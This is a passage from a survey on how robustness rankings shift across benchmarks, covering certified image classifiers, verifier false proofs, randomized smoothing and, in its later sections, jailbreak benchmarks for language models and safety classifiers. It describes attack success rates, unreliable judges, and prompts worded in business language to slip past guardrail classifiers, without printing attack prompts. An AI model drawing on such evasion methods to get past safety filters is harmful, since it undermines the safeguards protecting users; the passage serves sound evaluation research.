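Eight of the 15 model pairs reverse order between CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and TinyImageNet, so Kendall's tau is (7 − 8) / 15, or −0.07. At face value, the CIFAR-10 ranking predicts the winner on TinyImageNet but not the order of the other models.

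Most of these reversals mean little, because the CIFAR-10 order is itself mostly chance. The top five methods at 8/255 lie within 0.30 points of one another, while a single score has a standard error of 0.48 points. Comparing the models on the same images lowers the standard error of the gap between two models to 0.33 points, since the six networks disagree on about 11% of images on average, but 10 of the 15 gaps are still smaller than that. Averaging over three seeds reorders the top five and changes tau from −0.07 to +0.07.

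Only CROWN-IBP changes rank by more than chance would explain. It is last on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by 2.5 points, but third on TinyImageNet, where it overtakes IBP, SABR and TAPS. Over three seeds, its TinyImageNet lead is 1.8 points over IBP (nearly seven standard errors), 0.55 over SABR (about two) and 0.15 over TAPS (less than one). It could therefore be fourth rather than third, but the reversal with IBP is well supported. IBP's fall to last place and MTL-IBP's large lead are also real differences on TinyImageNet, but they don't reverse an established CIFAR-10 ranking, since both methods were in the tie there.

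CROWN-IBP's change in rank between CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255 may be due to the radius rather than the dataset, since both change at once. Many papers omit the intermediate setting, CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but CTBench includes it. Moving from 8/255 to 2/255 on CIFAR-10 reverses the order of five pairs of methods (tau 0.33), while moving from CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to TinyImageNet at 1/255 reverses only three (tau 0.60). CROWN-IBP beats IBP at both small radii and loses at the large one, so the radius is the likelier cause of that reversal. With six methods and near-ties at 8/255, the two tau values are too uncertain to prove that radius generally affects rankings more than dataset does.

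Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found more worrying variation due to chance. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier proved robustness in 54.3% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. They compared this variation with the gains reported in 11 papers, the largest of which were at most 9.85 points, and concluded that results in the field are probably unconvincing.

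That comparison is unfair to certified training because Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to make proofs possible, and tested only 100 images per network. The networks that Mao and colleagues trained for certification had standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.68 points over three seeds. Variation of that size could reorder the top five at 8/255 but is far too small to explain an eight-point lead. On photographs of Mars, Le and Cao also found a correlation as low as 0.31 between networks' scores on one half of the images and their scores on the other. But each half had only 50 images, which gives each score a standard error of about seven points, roughly the spread between those networks.

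### A second round of tuning

The value of equal tuning depends on the range of settings researchers try. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched a wider range for four of the methods, running 300 trials per method and task. They included settings that earlier work had dropped, such as a gradual shift from ordinary loss to IBP loss.

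SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 20.96% in CTBench to 28.86%, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose by ten points. This 7.9-point gain in certified accuracy is more than three times the gap between second and last place in the TinyImageNet column above. It moves SABR from fifth place to just behind MTL-IBP, which also rose, to 30.67%. CROWN-IBP's apparent win over SABR was therefore a result of tuning.

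CROWN-IBP's last place on CIFAR-10 also owed something to implementation. Mao and colleagues used a cheaper version of the method that scales to many classes. Kaulen and colleagues used the original version on CIFAR-10 because it worked better, and reached 34.41% at 8/255 instead of 32.59%. The reversal with IBP survives, but in a weaker form:

| CROWN-IBP's lead over IBP | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
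|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +1.12 points | +4.95 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −2.69 points | −0.94 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +2.32 points | +0.60 points |

*For Kaulen and colleagues, the figures use the higher certified accuracy of the two configurations they list for each method.*

Kaulen and colleagues' main argument is that a single score doesn't show how a method trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Each method's settings control this trade-off, so each method produces a curve of possible results. They keep the *Pareto front*, the configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without losing on the other. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP have the best fronts where ordinary accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP have the best fronts where certified accuracy is high. One paper could therefore rank IBP first and another rank it last,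 both correctly, by choosing different points on the curves.

Both teams tuned on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call this common practice in the field and clearly problematic, and they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255, so they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on. But tuning on test images is a more serious concern here than in choosing a checkpoint, where Rice and colleagues found a gain of only 0.2 points, because 300 configurations can differ widely and offer many more chances of a lucky score.

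### How the verifier and the attack change the order

A weak verifier distorts a certified ranking by underestimating robustness, whereas a weak attack distorts an empirical ranking by overestimating it. Mao and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255 with three verifiers. Two of them compute a single set of bounds. The third, MN-BaB, also uses branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and bounds each case separately.

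| Training method | IBP verifier | CROWN-IBP verifier | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The order under MN-BaB is the reverse of the order under the IBP verifier, so tau is −1. The methods that put the least weight on IBP during training produce networks for which IBP bounds are nearly useless, and only MN-BaB, which needs more compute, can measure these networks' robustness. But two strong branch-and-bound verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

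Certified training also lets researchers settle the order of some networks, which an attack leaderboard cannot do. At 2/255, MN-BaB proves that the SABR network withstands every allowed change on at least 63.61% of the test images, and attacks show that the TAPS network does so on at most 62.62%. No future attack can reverse that order on these images. The same reasoning settles the order of 12 of the 15 pairs at 2/255, leaving only the three pairs among MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR unsettled. At 8/255 it settles only the five pairs that involve CROWN-IBP.

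Adversarially trained networks are at the other extreme. Mao and colleagues included plain PGD training and EDAC, a more recent variant:

| Training method | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 0% | 72.41% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| EDAC | about 0% | 72.42% | about 0% | 42.48% |
| IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
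| SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

EDAC has the highest accuracy under attack at both radii but ties for last in certified accuracy, so a single ranking of both kinds of model would put it at opposite ends depending on the measure. Among the six certified methods, the two measures produce similar rankings, which are identical at 2/255.

The entries of "about 0%" rest on very little evidence. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten test images, and it proved none of them robust within 1,000 seconds each. Zero successes out of ten is compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. Checking all 10,000 images at that rate could take up to 116 days per network, which explains why they tested so few. The result also depends on the verifier and its time limit, so the PGD network's true robust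 accuracy at 2/255 could be anywhere from near zero to 72.41%. Its good record against strong attacks makes the upper part of that range more plausible.

### Certified training and corruptions

Mao and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C and on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to handwritten digits. A network's rank in certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with its rank on the corrupted images. The results depended far more on the type of corruption. Certified training helped most with local corruptions such as blur, noise and pixelation. It did worse than ordinary training on corruptions that changed the whole image, such as changes in brightness and contrast. It helped more than adversarial training on digits reduced to their outlines, but less on digits with a stripe across them.

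This pattern makes sense because a certificate covers a small box around the original image, and a change in brightness moves every pixel well outside that box. The training objective does not reward robustness to such changes.

Mao and colleagues calculate each score by dividing a network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones, so a certified network can "generalise better" by this measure and still make many more mistakes than an ordinary one. This hardly matters on MNIST, where every network starts near 99%, but it matters a great deal on CIFAR-10. If the MTL-IBP network for 8/255 kept 90% of its 54.28% accuracy, it would classify 49% of corrupted images correctly. The ordinary network starts from 91.27%, so it could lose 46% of that accuracy and still do as well.

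### Randomized smoothing under corruptions

The methods in CTBench certify ℓ∞ robustness for fairly small networks, while randomized smoothing certifies ℓ2 robustness and works for much larger ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a full-resolution ImageNet classifier with 49% certified accuracy against perturbations with ℓ2 norm below 127/255.

The method adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. No change shorter than

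R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.58. Because the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, the certificate carries a small chance of error, commonly set at one in a thousand.

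*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) measures how image corruption affects these certificates. Its score is the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. For a smoothed ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise, the score fell 57%, from 0.600 on clean images to 0.256 on ImageNet-C. A similar CIFAR-10 network scored 0.461 on clean images and 0.448 under Gaussian noise, but only 0.187 in fog and 0.137 at reduced contrast.

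The explanation resembles the one Mintun and colleagues gave for ordinary corruption accuracy. Natural photographs have little fine-grained variation, while Gaussian noise has as much fine-grained variation as coarse. Training with Gaussian noise prepares a network for fine-grained damage, but fog and contrast changes alter the coarse structure of the image.

Sun and colleagues argue that the corruptions are not simply too hard, because leading models from RobustBench's corruption board keep high accuracy on them. But this compares those models' accuracy with the certified models' average radius. If p_A falls from 0.99 to 0.84, the certified radius at σ = 0.25 falls from 0.58 to 0.25, although the answer is still correct. Average radius can therefore fall by 57% while accuracy falls much less.

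The effect on rankings is moderate. Sun and colleagues compared ten ways of training smoothed CIFAR-10 networks. Between clean images and CIFAR-10-C, seven of the 45 pairs reverse and one ties, for a tau of 0.67. Four of the seven reversals involve training with Gaussian noise alone, which drops from sixth place to last. Between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-C̄, which Mintun and colleagues built to differ from CIFAR-10-C, only two pairs reverse and tau is 0.89. In one of these reversals, AutoAugment beats Gaussian noise alone by 0.009 on CIFAR-10-C and loses to it by 0.010 on CIFAR-10-C̄. Sun and colleagues describe this as overfitting to CIFAR-10-C, which is a strong term for such small margins.

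The ranking varies more between types of corruption than between these two averages. Sun and colleagues compared six training schemes on ImageNet-C. Training with Gaussian noise and a penalty for inconsistent predictions ranked first on fine-grained corruptions such as noise, but fifth on coarse ones such as fog. They found similar variation in accuracy among three leading models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard, none of which was best on every dataset and corruption type. They warned that relying on a single leaderboard can lead to leaderboard bias.

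They also built a benchmark, CIFAR-10-F, which covers the whole range from coarse to fine damage. Their training method, FourierMix, alters images across the same range. It beats a strong version of AugMix by 5.3% on CIFAR-10-C, 6.6% on CIFAR-10-C̄ and 11.8% on CIFAR-10-F. They point out that the training and test images look different and follow different formulas. Even so, the lead is largest on the benchmark that shares the method's design principle, so the smaller leads on the older benchmarks are better evidence for the method.

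### Certificates on unfamiliar kinds of images

Corruptions leave the underlying photograph the same. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested a larger change. They used PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes of object. They trained smoothed networks on three of these styles and certified them on the fourth. The average certified radius of a ResNet-50 fell by only about 6%.

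This figure probably understates the damage. Alhamoud and colleagues describe it as an average over correctly classified images, which would leave out images that a network misclassifies in the new style. In the same study, the accuracy of networks with ordinary training fell from 94.7% to 80.2% on a new style. On microscope images of tissue, networks trained on data from four hospitals lost about four times as much certified accuracy at a fifth hospital as networks had lost on PACS.

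A developer could not have estimated the loss from how different the new images looked from the training images. Photographs were the style least like the other three by a standard measure, yet networks trained without photographs had a slightly larger certified radius on them than on their training styles.

The order of models held up better than their scores. A vision transformer had a larger certified radius than the ResNet-50 on the unseen styles for every kind of change tested. Under AutoAttack, TRADES beat a version of PGD training on both the original and the unseen images of all five datasets. These comparisons involve only two models at a time, so they are limited evidence about rankings of many models, but they agree with OODRobustBench. Researchers have since tried to reduce the drop in scores. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) proposes GLEAN, a training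 framework that aims to keep certificates valid and useful across such changes.

### False proofs

Certified accuracy is a lower bound only if the verifier is correct, and verifiers are complicated programs. When one verifier reports a proof and no attack finds a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the proof is right. At a 2023 competition for verifiers, Marabou reported proofs for every case in a set of vision transformers, and the organisers later found the results unsound.

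Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created cases with known answers for *SoundnessBench*. For each case, they chose a random point near the edge of the allowed box and trained a small network to misclassify it by a tiny margin, while using adversarial training to make the network robust everywhere else. They kept a case only if neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and any reported proof of robustness for one of these cases is false.

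Three of the verifiers they tested reported false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN, winner of the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2025, wrongly "proved" 10 of the 206 cases in one of its two modes and 7 in the other.
- NeuralSAT made errors on the same two networks, because both programs rely on the same software library. The library handled one kind of averaging layer incorrectly, and its developers have fixed the fault.
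- The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly proved 29 cases, on vision transformers and on a network with an unusual activation function. Its developers suspect a problem with an external solver.

No verifier reported a false proof for the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, which made up 16 of the 26. CTBench uses networks of this type with batch normalisation added, so the faults found so far give no specific reason to doubt its scores. However, Zhou and colleagues did not test MN-BaB. Its results agree closely with OVAL's, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because the two programs rest on the same principles and could share an error.

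Rounding also causes errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network's outputs can differ slightly from those the verifier calculates. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to provoke such errors, on which 3% of the verdicts were wrong. They also cite a finding from the 2025 competition that the same verification can give different results on different hardware.

The competition has since made false proofs easier to catch. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of SoundnessBench cases that all have counterexamples, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) added a residual network, which is closer to what researchers use in practice. An error on a few cases would barely change an eight-point lead in certified accuracy. But five methods are within 0.30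 points of one another on CIFAR-10, and thirty false proofs would be enough to move the last of them to the top.

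## Robustness benchmarks for language models

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. For these models, robustness usually means how well a model follows its developer's rules when someone words a prompt to make it break them. Researchers call a successful attack a jailbreak. To test a model, they send it a list of harmful requests, apply one or more attacks to each, and report the *attack success rate*, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. A model with a lower rate appears more robust.

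### What an attack success rate measures

For image classifiers, a threat model such as ℓ∞ 8/255 specifies exactly what an attacker may do, and an attack succeeds if the classifier's answer is wrong. Researchers have not agreed on a threat model or a criterion for success for language models. A user may type anything. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the difficulty of breaking a model. In practice, researchers rank models by how often or how quickly existing attacks succeed. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of interpretation, and researchers usually use another language model, called a *judge*, to decide.

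On image benchmarks, testing a model with an attack can only overestimate its robustness. Language model benchmarks that rely on a judge lack this guarantee, because the judge may misclassify a harmless answer as harmful and make the model look less robust than it is.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser threat model with three parts: a definition of a harmful answer, a distribution of requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two success rates can then be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and the prompts and judge measure those quantities accurately. Many published comparisons fail the first requirement. A success rate based on one attempt per request and one based on the best of 100 attempts measure different things, just as two-year and three-year survival rates do in medicine.

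Beyer and colleagues note that extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers to the same request.

### Small prompt sets

Most sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and many researchers use only some of them. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. By the same formula as for images, a success rate of 30% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4.6 points, ten times that of a 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two models with independent errors would have to differ by about 13 points for the gap to be statistically significant.

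As a case study, Beyer and colleagues examined OpenAI's report that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier leading models. They compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public prompt sets, estimating some counts from a published chart. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

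| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, 313 harmful prompts, automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| The same prompts, human raters | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| XSTest, 250 harmless prompts | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

*Share of prompts handled correctly.*

The automated judge scored Claude 11.1 points too low and o1 4.5 points too low, and this difference created most of the apparent gap between them. Testing more prompts would not have removed the error, and would have made the misleading result look more certain. Beyer and colleagues still accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because it also rests on larger internal test sets.

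Their significance tests treat the two models' results as independent, which may be too strict. The XSTest gap would be significant under a paired test if the models disagreed on 26 prompts or fewer, compared with the roughly 42 expected if their errors were independent.

### Differences in test code

Researchers can also get different results from the same attack and the same model. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts, using several configurations that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On an older Llama model, mishandling a single whitespace character lowered the rate from 91% to 63% without producing an error message.

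Most evaluations also have the model choose its most probable next word at every step, so that each prompt always gets the same answer. Deployed chatbots usually sample from several likely words instead, so a model that refuses a prompt under evaluation may sometimes give a harmful answer to it in ordinary use.

### How often judges are wrong

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges by running ten attacks on 25 models with 300 prompts from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Both judges scored 5.27 million answers. The attack success rates they produced differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Because the gap varied from model to model, the choice of judge can change how the models rank.

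*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human ratings of 6,642 answers to check four judges. The answers came from four models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time.

This test was unusually hard because people rated only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The test also provides little evidence about harmful answers that the other judge missed. But attack success rates depend on flagged answers, so errors on them matter. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful, the order of the attacks changed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest original rate ended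 up with the lowest. The corrected rates may be too low because the correction removes false alarms without adding back missed harms.

Small changes in a judge's instructions also affect how harmful a model appears. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of one judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The models' rankings varied less. Kendall's tau between two versions averaged 0.89, which means that fewer than one of the 15 model pairs changed order on average. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and most reversals occurred in the middle of the ranking.

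Most of the variation in Zhang's scores came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set. The harmful rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points between versions, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate varied by about 12 points, and copyright requests could account for up to 10 of those points. Judges may therefore be more consistent on other harms than the overall figure suggests. However, Beyer and colleagues left out copyright requests and still found large differences between their two judges.

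Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different output style could also raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

### Rankings across prompt sets and judges

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on every combination of prompts and scoring methods from five benchmarks to separate the effects of the two. A model's unsafe rate varied with a median standard deviation of 15.5 points when the scoring method changed, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed. Scoring had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result only suggestive because the sample is small.

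One scoring method was almost useless for comparing models because it flagged 97.4% of the answers to its own prompts. The other four flagged 12% to 45% of the same answers. Even without that method, a model retrained for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks, while the safest model was always among the three with the fewest unsafe answers. Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, where it is harder to distinguish explaining a risk from helping someone exploit it.

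*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar problem for small language models. On three test suites, including HarmBench, the models' ranking changed substantially with the treatment of answers that the judge marked as ambiguous. The ranking was more stable on Simple Safety Tests, which produced fewer such answers.

There is also evidence of stable rankings. *SSP-Bench* (2026) rebuilt its safety benchmark using three much stronger models in place of the three small ones that steer the generation of test items. The two versions' rankings by refusal rate had a Kendall's tau of 0.93. Since the rest of the procedure stayed the same, independently designed benchmarks would probably agree less.

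Question format can also affect scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and the tendency to agree with the user, without any attacks. Asking the same questions in open-ended rather than multiple-choice form raised measured safety by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 on the agreement test. Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined score over four benchmarks would distinguish six models. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the combined score is reliable.

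### Safety classifiers on new prompts

Many companies place a safety classifier in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten such classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones, and compared nine of the classifiers' scores on the two sets.

Accuracy on the two sets is not directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only ten of the new ones are. A classifier that lets nearly everything through therefore does much better on the public set. The last two columns give the estimated share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught, assuming it did equally well on the harmless prompts in both sets.

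| Classifier | Public score (rank) | New score (rank) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% (1) | 33.8% (5) | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% (2) | 41.5% (4) | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% (3) | 46.9% (3) | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% (4) | 27.6% (7) | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% (5) | 24.1% (9) | 49% | 19% |
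| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% (6) | 51.0% (1) | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% (7) | 29.7% (6) | 34% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% (8) | 49.7% (2) | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% (9) | 24.8% (8) | 22% | 19% |

Kendall's tau between the two published rankings is 0.06, so they are almost unrelated. Counting only harmful prompts raises it to about 0.28. LlamaGuard-3-8B's score fell by 26 points mainly because the new set has so few harmless prompts, but Qwen3Guard's score falls by about 61 points even when only harmful prompts are counted.

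Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or seen their prompts in training, but acknowledges that the data can't prove this. The new prompts may simply be harder. Young wrote them in the language of business and research, expecting such wording to get past the classifiers. One published example is a question about what protects a company against social engineering, which many developers would want a chatbot to answer. The two classifiers that lead on the new set also wrongly block about a third of harmless prompts, but this barely lowers their scores because the set has only ten harmless prompts. With 145 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about eight points.

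*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides stronger evidence of fitting to familiar data, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. A classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUC was 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. The share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

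Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin showed that another classifier could do this 96.6% of the time. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, which may not use the same scale. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

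A single average can hide how much a classifier's performance varies between domains and between runs. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 classifiers in eight domains and reports that they specialise by domain but perform consistently within each one. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports large differences between repeated runs. On seven benchmarks, the standard deviation of ShieldGemma's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that were harmful, was 5 to 12 points. The variation between runs of AutoAttack is negligible by comparison.

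### The case for small, imperfect benchmarks

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so larger prompt sets would exclude researchers with little computing power. Small sets are enough to detect large effects. If an attack succeeded on all 50 prompts in a test, its true success rate would be at least 93% with 95% confidence. Similarly, 100 carefully chosen questions can approximate a model's score on MMLU, a general test with more than 15,000 questions. Language is ambiguous, so a perfect measure of harm may not exist, and judges keep improving. Image generation also advanced quickly even though researchers had criticised its standard metrics.

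These reasons justify using small sets for early experiments and for showing that a defence fails. They give less reason to trust a ranking, because adjacent entries may differ by a few points and the judge may be biased towards one of them. The comparison with image generation is also imperfect, because people could see that the pictures were getting better but need tests to detect an improvement in robustness.

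### What carries over from image classifiers

Overfitting to a fixed set of attacks affects language models too. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness. Beyer and colleagues describe a milder case, R2D2, a model trained against one automated attack. It resisted other attacks with the same kind of objective fairly well but remained vulnerable to one with a different objective.

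Language models have no comparable counterpart to certified accuracy, since a proof requires an exact set of allowed inputs and an exact definition of failure. Without the lower bound on robustness that certified accuracy provides, researchers can't permanently settle which of two language models is more robust, though Mao and colleagues could do so for some pairs of image classifiers.

Language models also lack an equivalent of RobustBench. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, are attempts to standardise the tests, but Beyer and colleagues report that many researchers still write their own code because they find the shared tools inflexible or unreliable. A ranking compiled from published success rates would therefore mix differences between models with differences in prompts, code and judges.

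## Reporting several benchmarks: designs, costs and objections

Multi-benchmark reporting means publishing a model's results on several datasets, threat models and corruption sets instead of one headline score. RobustBench covers three datasets and several kinds of perturbation, but ranks models on a separate board for each. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board doesn't show how a model performs under ℓ2 attacks or fog. A multi-benchmark report would put these results side by side. Anyone who wants a single winner would then have to combine them, and the winner can depend on how they are combined.

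### What a report could contain

A full report on one model could have five parts:

- A table of robust accuracy, with a row for each dataset and a column for each threat model, plus accuracy on unaltered images. Rows for other datasets describe the training method rather than a single network.
- A worst-case figure.
- A rank interval, meaning the range of places the model could plausibly hold if the test images had been different.
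- Certified accuracy next to empirical accuracy, with the verifier and its time limit. The cell should stay blank if nobody ran a verifier.
- Accuracy on a corruption set that the organisers keep secret. RobustBench could add one easily, because entrants already share their weights with the team.

The worst-case figure needs the most care. Its simplest form is the lowest score in the table. A stricter form counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under one attack and 50% under another, the simplest form gives 50%, while the stricter form gives anything from 10% to 50%, depending on how many images both attacks break.

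An average over attacks is a poor substitute, because a real attacker needs only one that works. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults that Nicholas Carlini found in DEEPSEC, an earlier test suite.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, also recommend publishing results for the group on which a model does worst. For an image classifier, the groups could be classes. Croce and colleagues found that ℓ∞ attacks cause an unusually large drop in robust CIFAR-10 models' accuracy on pictures of deer, which an overall score hides.

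### Four models in three columns

Four CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models from OODRobustBench show how extra benchmark columns can change a comparison. BDM is the larger of the two Better Diffusion Models networks, AS is adaptive smoothing, and HAT and HE are the two models whose ranks changed most under distribution shift.

| Model | Original images | Shifted images | Unforeseen attacks | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
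| BDM | 70.8% | 44.5% | 35.8% | 50.4% | 35.8% |
| AS | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 53.2% | 43.3% |
| HAT | 61.0% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 42.1% | 30.2% |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 32.5% |

On the original images, the models rank in the order BDM, AS, HAT, HE. Ranking them by either the mean or the minimum gives AS, BDM, HE, HAT. The third column causes the whole change, because the models keep their original order on shifted images and in any average of the first two columns.

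The third column doesn't need much weight to have this effect. If the other two columns split the remaining weight equally, AS overtakes BDM once the third column has about 10% of the total, HE overtakes HAT at about 23%, and HE overtakes BDM above 58%. The other three pairs never change order, because AS beats both HAT and HE in every column and BDM beats HAT in every column. No choice of weights can therefore put HAT or HE first.

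The attacks in the third column are also the least tested. AS would lose its lead in the mean if stronger attacks lowered its score there by about 8.5 points, and HE would fall behind HAT if its score dropped by 6.2. Drops of that size were not unusual when Croce and Hein re-tested published defences. The column also averages six attacks, so even the minimum in the table isn't strictly a worst case.

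### Rules for combining the columns

Averaging scores treats a point on one benchmark as worth the same as a point on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) questions that assumption and proposes voting rules instead. Each benchmark ranks the models like a voter, and only these rankings affect the result.

| Rule | Which model ranks higher | Order of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The one with the higher average score | AS, BDM, HE, HAT |
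| Minimum | The one with the higher lowest score | AS, BDM, HE, HAT |
| Median | The one with the higher middle score | AS, HE, BDM, HAT |
| Pairwise majority | The one that wins in more columns | BDM, AS, HAT, HE |
| Mean win rate | The one that wins more of its comparisons with all the other models | BDM and AS tie, then HAT and HE tie |

The same twelve numbers give four different results. Majority voting reproduces the original order because two of the three columns match it, regardless of how large the gaps in the third are. The choice of columns also affects the result. AS is more accurate than BDM on unaltered images (95.2% against 93.3%), so adding a column for that accuracy would turn BDM's majority over AS into a tie.

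Adding other models to the table can also change the order of two models under mean win rate, even when the two models' own scores stay the same. If the table held only BDM, AS and HAT, BDM would win five of its six comparisons and AS four. Adding HE brings them level at seven out of nine. If a model from OODRobustBench that scores 64.7%, 39.7% and 37.0% is added as well, AS leads by ten wins to nine.

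Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, trace this problem to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. With at least three models and three benchmarks, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single benchmark decides every comparison.
- If every benchmark ranks A above B, so does the combined ranking.
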